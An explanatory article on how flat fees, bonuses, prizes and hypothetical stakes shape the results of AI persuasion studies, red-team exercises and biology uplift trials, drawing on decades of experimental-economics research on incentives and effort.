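# How Pay and Stakes Affect the Results of AI Persuasion and Red-Team Evaluations

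## What stakes are and whose performance they can change

Researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems partly by watching what people do with them. They ask whether a chatbot can change someone's mind, whether a determined user can get it to produce something harmful, and whether it helps an untrained person carry out a dangerous task. They use the answers in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause serious harm. Many participants are online workers or volunteers earning a modest sum, and they lose little if they try half-heartedly or let a chatbot talk them into a wrong answer. Outside the study, a fraudster's income depends on deceiving people, and his victim may lose her savings.

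Stakes here are what a participant really gains or loses, in money or otherwise, depending on the outcome of the task. The studies put people in several different roles, and low effort in one role can shift a result in the opposite direction from low effort in another. Low stakes therefore don't always cause a test to understate the danger by making people look less capable than they are.

### Persuasion studies, red-team exercises and uplift trials

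In a persuasion study, a persuader, who may be a person or a model, tries to change a receiver's answer, opinion or choice. Many such studies include human persuaders as a baseline for the model's performance. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 Americans through the online platform Prolific. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The persuader had to argue for the right answer on some questions and for the wrong one on others. Everyone received £5 for about half an hour, and the best performers received a bonus. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons typically rewarded neither the persuader for persuading nor the receiver for being right.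 Results vary across the field, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools comparisons of AI and human persuaders, attributes much of the variation to the context of each study, which may include pay.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the flaws. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. People carried out the attacks in 38 of them, and software did in the other 190. The human attackers ranged from crowdworkers and lay participants to licensed professionals and security practitioners, and engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some organisers offered a fixed payment, some offered prize money, and some appealed to people's wish to contribute to AI safety.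 Money cannot motivate an attacking model, so questions about pay concern the human attackers and the effort people put into building the automated attacks.

An uplift trial measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Typically one group, or arm, of novices gets a model and the other gets only ordinary internet access. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the task was a sequence of laboratory procedures in cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of 77 people with a model completed it, against five of 76 without. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where people worked at a computer, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also requires people to keep coming back. In the laboratory trial 64 people in each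 arm stayed for the full duration, so roughly one in six did not. Organisers can pay for attendance, for finished steps or for both, and each choice rewards different behaviour. A person paid only to attend, for example, earns the same whether or not they try to work out why a culture failed.

### Flat fees, bonuses, prizes and imaginary money

A flat fee is paid for taking part, regardless of performance. A performance bonus rises with measured success on the task. Some researchers pay a few cents for each correct answer, and others pay a lump sum to participants who score above a threshold. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) describes one scheme that paid $1 for finishing and another $5 to anyone whose accuracy exceeded 65%. A second scheme added five cents for each correct prediction and deducted two for each wrong one.

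A prize is a bonus that only the top performers receive. Liu and colleagues used a scheme close to this. They paid £10 each to the 50 most persuasive persuaders, about one in seven, and to the 50 most accurate quiz takers among those who had faced a persuader, about one in fourteen. The bonuses averaged about £1.41 per persuader and 71 pence per eligible quiz taker. Whether a prize like this motivates someone depends heavily on how they expect to rank. A persuader who expects to finish in the middle has little reason to write one more message, and so does one who feels sure of winning.

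Stakes are hypothetical when participants' choices have no real consequences for them. For example, a researcher might ask someone to imagine investing their savings and then have a chatbot recommend a fund. The participant may be paid £5 for the session, but the stakes are still hypothetical because the payment is the same whichever fund they choose.

Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 studies of crowdworkers making decisions with AI assistance, a neighbouring field that draws on the same pool of workers. Base pay appeared in 83 of the papers, a bonus in 52, and both in 47. Most researchers set the amounts by rule of thumb. Only 12 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results.

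### When pay controls motivation

Papers by the economist Vernon Smith in 1976 and 1982 set out the theory of what a payment must do before an experimenter can rely on it. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, lists three central conditions: people must prefer more of the reward to less (monotonicity), the reward must depend on what they do (salience), and it must outweigh their other motives, including the wish to be finished (dominance).

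*Incentives*, by Cox and Sadiraj, describes a kind of market experiment that illustrates the conditions. In one such experiment, the experimenter tells a buyer that a worthless token has a value of $10 to her, and promises to pay her the difference between $10 and the price she negotiates. If she buys at $7 she earns $3, and if she haggles the seller down to $6 she earns $4. As long as she likes money, she has a reason to bargain as though she wanted the token. If the experimenter instead pays her $10 for turning up and nothing for the trade, she still likes money, but the price no longer affects how much she gets, so the payment gives her no reason to bargain. If the experimenter keeps the original promise but changes the amounts to cents, her pay depends on the price again, but the reward no longer dominates, because few people will argue for five minutes to gain a penny.

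The same reasoning fits in one line. Let *e* be a participant's effort, *w* the flat fee, *b* the bonus for success, *p(e)* the chance of success at that effort, and *c(e)* the cost of the effort in time and tedium. The participant's net gain is

*w* + *b* × *p(e)* − *c(e)*

A little more effort is worth making only while it adds more to *b* × *p(e)* than to *c(e)*. The fee *w* stays the same whatever the person does, so raising it from £5 to £50 would change who accepts the job without giving anyone who has accepted it a financial reason to work harder. Even a generous bonus can do little if *p(e)* barely rises with effort because the task needs knowledge that the person lacks. Pay can raise performance only on an effort-responsive task, one on which trying harder reliably improves the result.

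The formula leaves out people's reasons for trying other than money. It predicts that participants with no bonus will make the least effort the researcher will accept, but many do more because they enjoy the puzzle or feel they owe the researcher honest work. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, accepted that people may attach a "game value" to make-believe profits, and that this value can reinforce a money reward. He objected to relying on it because results would then vary more with the experimenter, the group of subjects and the difficulty of the task. Gneezy goes further, arguing that such inner motivation can be strong and that a small payment can weaken it, which economists call crowding out. A badly chosen bonus may therefore lead to worse performance than no bonus.

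The same sum also matters more to some people than to others. Alston, Deryugina and Shurchkov (2025), in *Leaving Money on the Table*, offered 1,116 people, mostly academics and doctoral students, a choice of reward for a seven-minute survey: a $5 gift card, a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 card, or nothing. Eighteen percent chose nothing, including about 1% of people under 30 and almost half of those aged 60 and over. People chose at the end of the survey, so their choices show how much they wanted the money, not how hard they had worked for it, and academics are not typical of Prolific participants. Still, paying every participant the same amount does not ensure that they all have the same stakes.

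Participants also have to know about the reward and believe in it. Kaur and colleagues mention a study whose organisers promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half of participants, then quietly paid it to all of them. Only the promise could have affected how hard participants tried, because they didn't know everyone would be paid.

### Effort, caution and who signs up

Pay can change a result in three ways, which need different remedies. The most familiar is by increasing effort. When a bonus is available, a persuader may think about what would convince the particular person they are talking to, and a red teamer may keep trying after many failed attacks.

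Stakes can also make people more cautious, which does not always take effort. A receiver who will lose money for a wrong answer may ask the persuader for evidence or stick with what she already knew, but she can also simply decide to distrust a stranger. Caution can also reduce activity. If a red-team organiser deducts money for invalid reports, participants may submit only the flaws they feel sure about, and the exercise may miss unusual, partly understood failures that were worth investigating.

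Pay also affects who signs up and who stays. The result is a selection effect, in which results differ because different people take part, not because the same people try harder. A $10,000 prize might attract professional security researchers who would ignore a $20 fee. If they find more flaws than the usual crowdworkers, evaluators still learn something about the system, but very little about what the crowdworkers could have done with better motivation. Cox and Sadiraj warn that paying money may attract people who respond more strongly to it, though they also cite an experiment on social preferences that found little selection of this kind. To separate selection from effort, a researcher can recruit everyone on the same terms, rather than through different advertisements, and only then randomly assign them to higher or lower stakes.

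### Which way the error runs

Human persuaders are the simplest case. If they do not care whether they succeed, they persuade less well, and a model can outperform them more easily. Liu and colleagues paid theirs partly because unmotivated participants "may artificially inflate the AI's perceived superiority". A study with unmotivated persuaders would understate human ability, as the general claim predicts, but it would leave readers too alarmed about the model.

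Low stakes may make receivers seem less able to resist persuasion than they are. Someone who loses nothing by being wrong may go along with whatever a confident stranger types, making every persuader look stronger than it would against a person protecting her own money. But Liu and colleagues cite work suggesting that low stakes can make persuasion easier and other work suggesting that they can prevent it. A bored receiver may also not read the argument at all.

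In red teaming, the error would be dangerous because attackers who stop after the obvious tricks miss flaws that someone more determined could find, and the system then looks safer than it is.

The effect of motivation is harder to predict in uplift trials, because low motivation can reduce success in both arms. Greater motivation might narrow the gap if people without a model searched the literature more persistently, or widen it if people with a model questioned the model further and checked its advice. Low success in both arms is consistent with either outcome.

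The table lists these possibilities as hypotheses to be tested. A hypothesis fails if people already try as hard, or take as much care, for a flat fee as they would with more at stake, or if extra effort or care would not change the outcome.

| Who has little at stake | What they may do | Error that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuaders | Argue briefly and give up early | The human baseline is too low, so the model looks better by comparison |
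| Receivers | Accept an answer without questioning it | Any persuader, human or model, looks stronger |
| Red teamers | Stop after the easy attacks | The system looks safer |
| Uplift participants | Give up sooner, with or without a model | Success is too low in both arms; measured uplift may be too high or too low |

One study can contain more than one of these errors, and each may affect different numbers. In the quiz experiment, quiz takers gave the answer that Claude wanted 67.5% of the time and the answer that a human persuader wanted 59.9% of the time. If the human persuaders didn't try hard, the gap of 7.6 percentage points is unreliable. If the quiz takers didn't care about being right, both percentages are suspect, since careless quiz takers would make Claude and the human persuaders look more persuasive than they are.

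## When higher pay improves performance and when it does not

Economists and psychologists have argued for decades about whether to pay experimental participants for doing well. In most of the resulting experiments, people did tasks unrelated to AI, such as memorising lists, bidding in auctions or fitting puzzles together. But these experiments test the assumption behind the worry about AI studies, that participants paid a flat fee would have done better with more at stake.

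### What 74 experiments found

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that compared different levels of performance pay, often including no pay. The most common result, found in 27 cases, was no change in average performance. Higher pay improved the average in 22 cases and worsened it in nine. Most of the others concern choices with no right answer, such as how much money to give a stranger, where people tend to be more generous when the money is imaginary.

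Pay helped most often in judgment, memory and clerical tasks. In an experiment by Libby and Lipe, auditing students tried to memorise 28 rules that a company might use to prevent fraud and error. Some received a flat $2. Others also earned ten cents for each rule they remembered, and the top five received another $5. Students with the bonus recalled 12.0 rules on average, against 9.8 for those without it. When the task was to pick out the same rules from a longer list, the bonus made little difference (16.3 against 15.8). Students can recall more rules by searching their memory for longer, but extra effort does little to help them recognise a rule they see on the page.

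Even tiny payments can improve performance. Kahneman and Peavler had people learn pairs such as "3" and "frogs", and offered one cent for remembering some pairs and five cents for others. People remembered 18% of the one-cent pairs and 55% of the five-cent pairs. Their pupils also widened slightly more for the five-cent pairs, which is a physical sign of mental effort. Some of the gap in recall may come from people shifting their attention from the one-cent pairs to the five-cent pairs, so paying five cents for every pair might not triple the total remembered.

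Camerer and Hogarth noticed that introducing a reward changed results more often than increasing an existing one. In a clerical experiment by Riedel, Nebeker and Cooper, people copied questionnaire answers onto machine-readable forms. Those offered a bonus worked faster and made fewer errors than those without one, but a bonus five times the size of the smallest was no more effective. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore learn more by comparing a flat fee with a modest bonus than by comparing a modest bonus with a large one.

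Higher pay often made results less variable even when it did not change the average. In an experiment by Fiorina and Plott, committees of five voted on a point in a two-dimensional space, and each member earned more the closer the result was to their own preferred point. Raising the reward from a few cents per unit of distance to a few dollars barely changed the average outcome, but the outcomes clustered much more tightly. Camerer and Hogarth think higher pay often does this by reducing the number of extreme answers from people who weren't thinking.

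Less scatter makes a real difference easier to detect with the same number of participants. It can also change the outcome of a group task that depends on one unusual person. Camerer and Hogarth give the example of research and development, where one person's discovery counts for everyone. Red teaming is similar because developers need only one attacker to find a flaw. The attackers' average score could stay the same even if the best attacker found something new or stopped trying odd ideas.

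The review is limited because Camerer and Hogarth covered only the studies they knew of and relevant articles from four leading economics journals, and they counted results without pooling the data. A small experiment can easily miss a moderate benefit and be counted as showing no effect. They also describe a 1998 meta-analysis by Jenkins and colleagues, which pooled 47 studies from applied psychology. Most of those studies found that pay increased the quantity of work, generally on clerical tasks. Only six measured quality, and there the effects were weak. In AI studies, a bonus could similarly lead a persuader to type more messages, or a red teamer to try more attacks, without making any of them better.

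### Effort, skill and the demands of the task

Camerer and Hogarth explain why pay helps in some tasks and not in others by comparing an experiment to a workplace. The participant supplies labour (mental effort) and capital (the knowledge, methods and habits she already has), and the task determines what combination of the two will produce a good result. A bonus can increase effort within minutes, but the skill needed for a hard problem may take years of practice.

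Higher pay does little to improve performance when a task is so easy that people already do well. In a mental arithmetic experiment, participants heard four digits and repeated them with zero or one added to each. They got 88% right when the reward was small. A larger reward made their pupils widen more but did not improve their accuracy.

Higher pay may also fail to improve performance when a task is very hard. Samuelson and Bazerman asked people to bid for a company whose value only the seller knew. Buyers need to realise that the seller will accept only if the company is worth little enough to make the bid attractive, and most people miss this. Playing for real money did not improve the typical bid.

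Skill can sometimes replace effort. Someone looking for the cheapest route through a network of towns can add up the cost of every route, which takes a long time, or can learn to work backwards from the destination. Practice can also improve performance as much as a large pay rise. Smith and Walker estimate that one session of experience in an auction brought bids closer to the theoretical prediction by about as much as a ten- or twentyfold increase in the reward. Drawing on several experiments, Camerer and Hogarth suggest a more modest rule of thumb, that a session of practice has at least as much effect as tripling pay. An evaluator worried about weak human performance should therefore consider giving people practice, or recruiting people who already have it, as well as paying more.

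Effort and skill may also reinforce each other. Rydval (2005), in *Capital and Labor Effects in a Recall Task*, reanalysed Libby and Lipe's data, dividing the students by how much they already knew about accounting. The more knowledgeable students recalled 10.3 rules on a flat fee, 13.2 if they learned of the bonus before they started memorising, and 14.3 if they learned of it just before they had to recall the rules. The corresponding figures for the less knowledgeable students were 8.9, 11.1 and 7.5, and none of the differences between these was statistically significant. This fits the idea that a bonus helps people who already have relevant knowledge. However, the two groups' responses to the bonus did not differ significantly, and with only 117 students the result is only suggestive.

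Nearly all of these experiments last an hour or two, so participants have to rely on the skills they already have. Outside the laboratory, a lasting reward gives people a reason to take classes, ask for advice and practise. Camerer and Hogarth conclude that short experiments may understate what incentives do in ordinary life. A professional fraudster can spend months learning which stories work, and a bigger bonus for a half-hour chat would not give a crowdworker that practice. A study could therefore find that pay makes no difference and still underestimate what a motivated person with time to learn could do.

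### A model of how much effort a bonus buys

A small model shows how effort, skill and pay combine. It takes the earlier formula for a participant's net gain and leaves out the flat fee, which does not affect her effort. Suppose that each hour of effort costs her *c* dollars in time and tedium, and that success earns her a bonus of *b* dollars. She chooses the number of hours, *e*, that maximises

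*b* × *p(e)* − *c* × *e*

Her chance of success, *p(e)*, starts at *p₀* if she makes no effort and approaches a ceiling, *pmax*, as she works longer:

*p(e)* = *p₀* + (*pmax* − *p₀*) × (1 − exp(−*k* × *e*))

*k* measures how quickly performance improves with effort. When *k* is 1, the first hour closes about 63% of the gap between *p₀* and *pmax*, and the second hour closes about 63% of what remains. Skill raises both *k* and *pmax*, because a skilled person makes faster progress and can get further.

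She should keep working until another minute costs as much as it adds to her expected bonus. In symbols, she stops when

*b* × *k* × (*pmax* − *p₀*) × exp(−*k* × *e*) = *c*

The expression (*pmax* − *p₀*) × exp(−*k* × *e*) is the distance still left between her chance of success and the ceiling. Dividing both sides by *b* × *k* shows that this distance is *c*/(*b* × *k*), so her chance of success when she stops is

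*p* = *pmax* − *c*/(*b* × *k*)

This holds only if *b* × *k* × (*pmax* − *p₀*) is greater than *c*. Otherwise starting is not worthwhile, so she makes no effort and her chance of success stays at *p₀*.

The following table gives her chance of success, and the hours she works, when *p₀* is 0.3 and effort costs $2 an hour.

| Bonus | Effort pays off quickly (*k* = 1, *pmax* = 0.9) | Effort pays off slowly (*k* = 0.2, *pmax* = 0.9) | Effort can achieve little (*k* = 1, *pmax* = 0.35) |
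|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.70 (1.1 hours) | 0.30 (no effort) | 0.30 (no effort) |
| $20 | 0.80 (1.8 hours) | 0.40 (0.9 hours) | 0.30 (no effort) |
| $40 | 0.85 (2.5 hours) | 0.65 (4.4 hours) | 0.30 (no effort) |

When performance rises quickly with effort, doubling the bonus halves the gap between performance and its maximum. Raising the bonus from $10 to $20 adds ten percentage points, and raising it from $20 to $40 adds only five. This may be one reason the first reward in an experiment so often matters more than later increases.

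When effort takes a while to produce results, the order reverses over this range. A $10 bonus makes no difference, but a $40 bonus more than doubles the chance of success. A researcher who compared only the $10 bonus with no bonus might therefore wrongly conclude that money is irrelevant. A null result from a small bonus does not show that a larger one would also fail.

The last column describes someone who lacks the knowledge the task requires. Even a $40 bonus gives her no reason to begin, because the expected gain from the first moment of work only just offsets the effort. A larger bonus would get her working, but even $400 would raise her chance of success only to 0.345. Teaching her something that raised the ceiling on her chance of success would help much more.

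So far the model has assumed that she cares only about money. Suppose instead that succeeding is worth another *m* dollars to her, out of pride, curiosity or a sense of duty. Her total reward for success is then *b* + *m*, which replaces *b* in the formula. If *m* is $20 and her chance of success rises quickly with effort, that chance is 0.80 with no bonus, 0.83 with a $10 bonus and 0.87 with a $40 bonus. The $40 bonus adds only seven percentage points, much less than it did for someone who cared only about money. Camerer and Hogarth similarly note that volunteers tend to have plenty of motivation already, and warn against assuming that reluctant participants will behave the same way.

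### Trying harder without doing better

Researchers in rich countries can rarely afford to offer every participant a bonus that is large relative to their income. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, therefore worked in Nairobi, where a bonus of about $130 exceeded the median participant's monthly income. They gave 1,236 university students problems that people often get wrong in predictable ways.

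Some problems tested base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is. For example, students estimated how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer, when only 1% of women screened have it. The correct answer is about 8%, and most people guess far too high. Other problems used the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Enke and colleagues gave both types of problem in an abstract version and a more intuitive one, such as checking which drinkers in a bar might be under age. Students also answered questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs five. Students also estimated unfamiliar quantities after seeing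 an irrelevant number, which tested for anchoring, the tendency of such numbers to pull estimates towards them.

Every student first answered two questions with no bonus. In the second part, which used a different kind of problem, Enke and colleagues randomly assigned whole sessions to a standard bonus of 130 shillings or a high bonus of 13,000. They told students the amount twice before the questions began, and about two-thirds of the students later remembered it exactly.

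The large bonus made students try harder, if time is a fair measure of effort. They spent 39% longer on each question than students with the standard bonus, or about 72 seconds more, but their results were barely better.

| Problem | Correct with standard bonus | Change with a bonus 100 times larger | Largest gain the data leave plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +9.9 points | 18 points |
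| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −2.7 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | +7.5 points | 18 points |
| Card selection, abstract | 19% | −4.8 points | 3 points |
| Card selection, intuitive | 59% | +2.8 points | 14 points |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The results in the final column, which are based on 95% confidence intervals, rule out more than a very small gain on the abstract problems, but a useful gain on the intuitive ones is still possible. In the anchoring task, the irrelevant number influenced estimates just as strongly when the bonus was large.

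Enke and colleagues suggest that these students needed a different way of looking at the problem, and that thinking for longer did not give them one. The exception fits this explanation, because anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can check the sum and see the mistake, but there is no obvious way to discover how to combine a base rate with a test result if you have never learned the method. Within each group, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of answering correctly.

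The students spent no more time with the standard bonus than with no bonus, and did only slightly better. This comparison is weaker because the questions without a bonus always came first, but it gives no sign that ordinary laboratory pay had much effect here.

Experts expected a larger effect. Enke and colleagues showed 68 people, 45 of them researchers and the rest Harvard students, the results without a bonus and asked them to forecast the results with a standard bonus and with a large one. On average, they predicted that the standard bonus would improve performance by 25% and the large one by another 25%. Their overestimate is a reason to ask for evidence when someone dismisses an AI study by saying that participants would obviously have done better for real money.

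The finding also agrees with Camerer and Hogarth's 1999 conjecture that no replicated study had made violations of rational choice disappear simply by raising the stakes. Gneezy cites one partial exception, in which Charness and colleagues offered modest incentives and found far fewer people committing the conjunction fallacy than in the original research. People commit this fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

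Puzzles without feedback provide limited evidence about how pay affects persuasion or red teaming. The students in Nairobi answered once and did not learn whether they were right. But a persuader can see that an argument has failed and try another, and a red teamer learns immediately whether the model refused. Camerer and Hogarth suspect that incentives and feedback strengthen each other, since motivation helps little when people can't tell how well they are doing.

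### Ability that participants had held back

School tests are a clearer case of people knowing more than their results showed. Governments use international tests to compare education systems, but pupils gain nothing from a good score. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) asked whether American pupils get low scores partly because they don't try.

Researchers gave 447 pupils in two American schools and 280 in three Shanghai schools a 25-minute mathematics test with 25 questions from past international tests. Roughly half the pupils were offered no reward. Just before the test, the other American pupils each received an envelope containing 25 one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. The others in Shanghai received a roughly equivalent sum in local currency. The pupils did not know about the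 money in advance, so it could not have led them to study more or to turn up on the day.

The American pupils with money at stake answered 1.4 to 1.6 more questions correctly, depending on the statistical adjustments. The gain in Shanghai was about a quarter of a question, which was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two countries' gains was significant. The gain was probably smaller in Shanghai because the pupils there were already trying, which means their *m* in the model was high.

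Without a monetary reward, American pupils left more and more questions blank as the test went on. The reward raised the share of questions they attempted in the second half by about ten percentage points. Their accuracy on the questions they attempted also rose by about four points, whereas simple guessing would have lowered it.

The money encouraged pupils at every level to attempt more questions, but those whose earlier results predicted fewer than about 11 correct answers scored hardly any higher. Gneezy and colleagues suspect that these pupils did not understand the material. The largest gains came from pupils near the American average, who could do the work but had not been trying.

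Gneezy and colleagues estimate that the same effect nationwide would have raised the United States from 36th to about 19th in the 2012 international mathematics rankings. They extrapolate from two schools, neither of which is representative of the country. The later journal version, *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2019), covers four Shanghai schools and reaches the same conclusion about the two groups of pupils.

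The unequal response is the important result for AI evaluations. When two groups take the same low-stakes test, the less motivated group looks less able than it is, so the comparison is wrong even though the test conditions were identical. A human baseline could have the same problem if, for example, one study recruited enthusiastic volunteers and another recruited bored crowdworkers.

Crowdworkers also respond to bonuses when a task leaves them room to improve. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) ran randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and offered some workers bonuses for high-quality work. The bonuses improved proofreading, where a worker who reads more carefully finds more errors, but they did not improve every task. Ho and colleagues concluded that the task had to be effort-responsive, meaning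 that more effort produces better work. The bonus also had to be large enough for workers to care about, but the exact standard they had to meet to earn it mattered much less.

They also found that workers without a bonus thought a client might reject poor work and refuse to pay for it. An apparently flat fee can therefore carry some stakes, because workers try hard enough to avoid rejection. If so, adding a bonus changes less than the researcher may think, and a small effect from the bonus doesn't show how people would behave with nothing to lose.

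### When a reward makes performance worse

In "Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All" (2000), Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had participants answer IQ test questions for no performance payment, a small payment or a larger one. Those offered the small payment did worse than those offered either none or a larger one. Gneezy uses the experiment to illustrate how payment can crowd out inner motivation.

The effort model can reproduce this if the payment lowers *m*. Without a bonus, the person who valued success in itself at $20 had a 0.80 chance of succeeding. If a $1 bonus makes the exercise feel like badly paid work and *m* falls to $5, her chance drops to 0.57. A $20 bonus would raise it to 0.82, even with *m* still at $5. A token bonus meant to motivate participants may therefore reduce their motivation.

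People may also judge a task by what it pays, taking a tiny reward as a sign that it is unimportant and a large one as a sign that it is unpleasant. Gneezy cites a study by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee in which residents became less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their community after being offered substantial compensation, apparently because the money made the site seem more dangerous. Offering people a large sum to help test a model for weapons-related knowledge could likewise make the work seem dangerous, and some might decline.

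The form of payment matters too. In the gift-card survey by Alston and colleagues, 57% chose a one-in-twenty chance of $100 and only 25% chose a certain $5. Most people dislike risk, so they should have preferred the certain amount. Alston and colleagues suspect that a $5 card seemed too much trouble to redeem, while a $100 card seemed worth it. But even a $100 card may not have been worth the trouble to everyone, since nine months later about a quarter of recipients had not used their cards, including nine of the 36 who had won $100.

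This indifference makes other experiments harder to interpret. If a researcher finds no difference in performance between a flat fee and a gift-card bonus, money may not improve performance on that task, or many participants may not have cared about the card. Alston and colleagues suggest explicitly letting participants refuse payment, so that researchers can identify the people whom the money did not motivate and check whether the results change without them.

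Very large rewards can make people want so badly to do well that they perform worse, which psychologists call choking under pressure. In 2009, Ariely and colleagues tested low, moderate and very high payments on tasks such as fitting pieces into a frame, throwing darts and memorising sequences. According to Gneezy, they found that very high payments could reduce performance. One explanation is that people start to monitor movements they would otherwise make automatically. Another is that excitement helps up to a point and then interferes with concentration. Camerer found a similar pattern in professional basketball, where players make a smaller share of their free throws in playoff games than in the regular season.

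Enke and colleagues found no reliable decline in performance, even with a bonus worth a month's income. The students had up to 100 minutes for about an hour's work, and the problems required no dexterity. Choking may therefore be a greater risk in a live conversation or a delicate laboratory procedure than in a written task without a deadline, but neither experiment tested that directly.

Extra effort can also make people's judgments worse, even when they are calm. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked participants to use students' grades to predict which of them had won honours. They gave participants a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it would be hard to beat. Participants with money at stake relied less on the formula and more on their own judgment, and made slightly worse predictions. Someone offered a bonus for accuracy might likewise overrule an AI model's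 advice when it was better than her own guess.

In an experiment by Glucksberg, the same prizes sped people up on one version of a puzzle and slowed them down on another. Participants had to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. The fastest quarter of participants earned about $24 in 1997 money, and the single fastest earned about $94. With a visual clue that made the solution easier to see, the prizes cut the average time from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. Without the clue, they raised it from 7.4 minutes to 11.1. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people who are trying very hard may keep pursuing the obvious approach and take longer to notice the unusual one. They also describe many of the findings that incentives hurt performance as controversial and in need of replication, so the experiment is a weak reason to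 refuse to pay red teamers, but a better reason to check whether a competition with prizes for speed produces many versions of the same attack.

### The dispute over paying every participant

Performance pay is close to a requirement for publication in experimental economics. In their widely used 1993 textbook, Davis and Holt called the failure to use adequate financial rewards a "fatal error". Camerer and Hogarth searched the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997, and every experiment they found paid participants for performance. Psychologists have generally considered a flat fee or course credit sufficient.

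In 2001, Hertwig and Ortmann defended economists' practice of paying participants. Gneezy reports that they looked at 186 studies from a journal of decision research and concluded that payment often brings people's decisions closer to the theoretical ideal and can make them much less variable. But only ten of the studies had systematically compared payment with no payment, and five of those found no significant overall effect. The case for always paying therefore rests partly on the view that wasting some money on unnecessary payments is better than risking a misleading published result by not paying when it matters.

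That argument is weaker if payment can itself distort results, which is the main concern of Gneezy's recent reassessment. Besides crowding out and choking, he worries about complicated payment rules. One popular method for measuring beliefs pays people by a formula designed to make honest answers the most rewarding. When Danz and colleagues explained the formula to participants who already knew the correct probability, more than 40% of the reports were wrong. People were most truthful when the researchers left out the numerical details. Gneezy adds that requiring payment excludes researchers with small budgets, and that clearer instructions or more time may sometimes work as well for less money.

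Gneezy still thinks payment should be the standard practice in experimental economics, but he objects to treating it as a rule without exceptions. He also credits the field's strict procedures for its replication record. In the large replication projects he cites, 61% of economics experiments replicated, compared with 36% in psychology. The two fields also differ in ways other than payment, such as economists' ban on deceiving participants, so these figures don't show how much payment contributed. Gneezy co-authored several of the most important studies on his side of the argument, including the IQ experiment, the work on choking and the Nairobi experiment, so they are not fully independent of one another, even though they used different tasks and collaborators.

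In 1999, Camerer and Hogarth proposed as a compromise that referees who want to reject a study for not paying participants should have to cite evidence that pay matters in similar tasks, and that researchers could defend not paying by citing evidence that it doesn't. Where the evidence is mixed, they recommended running the experiment with different levels of pay and reporting the results. Hertwig and Ortmann made a similar recommendation, which they called the "do-it-both-ways" rule. Kühberger, a psychologist, replied that this would waste money without a theory of when payment should matter.

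Much of Gneezy's argument for exceptions concerns experiments that measure preferences or beliefs, where there may be no performance to improve and an elaborate reward can confuse people. But people can do better or worse at persuading a stranger, breaking a model's safeguards or culturing cells. Whether a bonus would improve their performance depends on how hard they already try and what they know how to do. Researchers can measure both by giving a randomly chosen group the bonus and a second group some practice.

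## What comparisons of hypothetical and real payment found

Many experiments test people's choices rather than their ability, such as what they would pay to protect a forest, whether they would take a gamble, or how much money they would share with a stranger. People can answer carefully and sincerely and still act differently when the money is their own. Hypothetical bias is the difference in a result caused by using hypothetical instead of real stakes. A persuasion study may have this bias whenever receivers say what they would buy, donate or reveal but never have to follow through.

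### How researchers measure the bias

In the standard experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to face the consequences of their choices and others to imagine them. Suppose everyone names the most they would pay for a mug. People in the real group, who know they may have to hand over the money, offer £4 on average, while people in the hypothetical group offer £6. The hypothetical bias is £2, or 50% of the real value.

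Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, writes the comparison as

*Y* = *α* + *δ* × *S* + *ε*

*Y* is a person's answer, and *S* is 1 if the stakes are hypothetical and 0 if they are real. *α* is the average answer with real stakes (£4), *δ* is the hypothetical bias (£2), and *ε* covers everything else that makes people's answers differ. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, subtracting the real-stakes average from the hypothetical-stakes average gives an estimate of *δ*. Fitzgerald argues that this difference provides little evidence about whether stakes change a treatment effect, but it is the right measure when researchers want to know the average itself.

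Some researchers add a third group, whose members each have a small chance, often one in ten, that their choice will count. This costs much less than paying everyone.

### What people say they would pay

Governments sometimes need to put a price on things nobody sells, such as a clean lake. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers ask people what they would pay for such a public good but don't collect the money.

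People usually overstate how much they would pay when the payment is hypothetical. *Experimental Evidence on the Existence of Hypothetical Bias in Value Elicitation Methods* (Harrison and Rutström, 2008) reviewed 35 studies of willingness to pay. By Fitzgerald's count, 16 found a statistically significant bias, 17 found a difference but did not show that it was more than chance, and two found no bias. In a yogurt-buying experiment that Fitzgerald reanalysed, people were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a yogurt when they would not have to pay for it.

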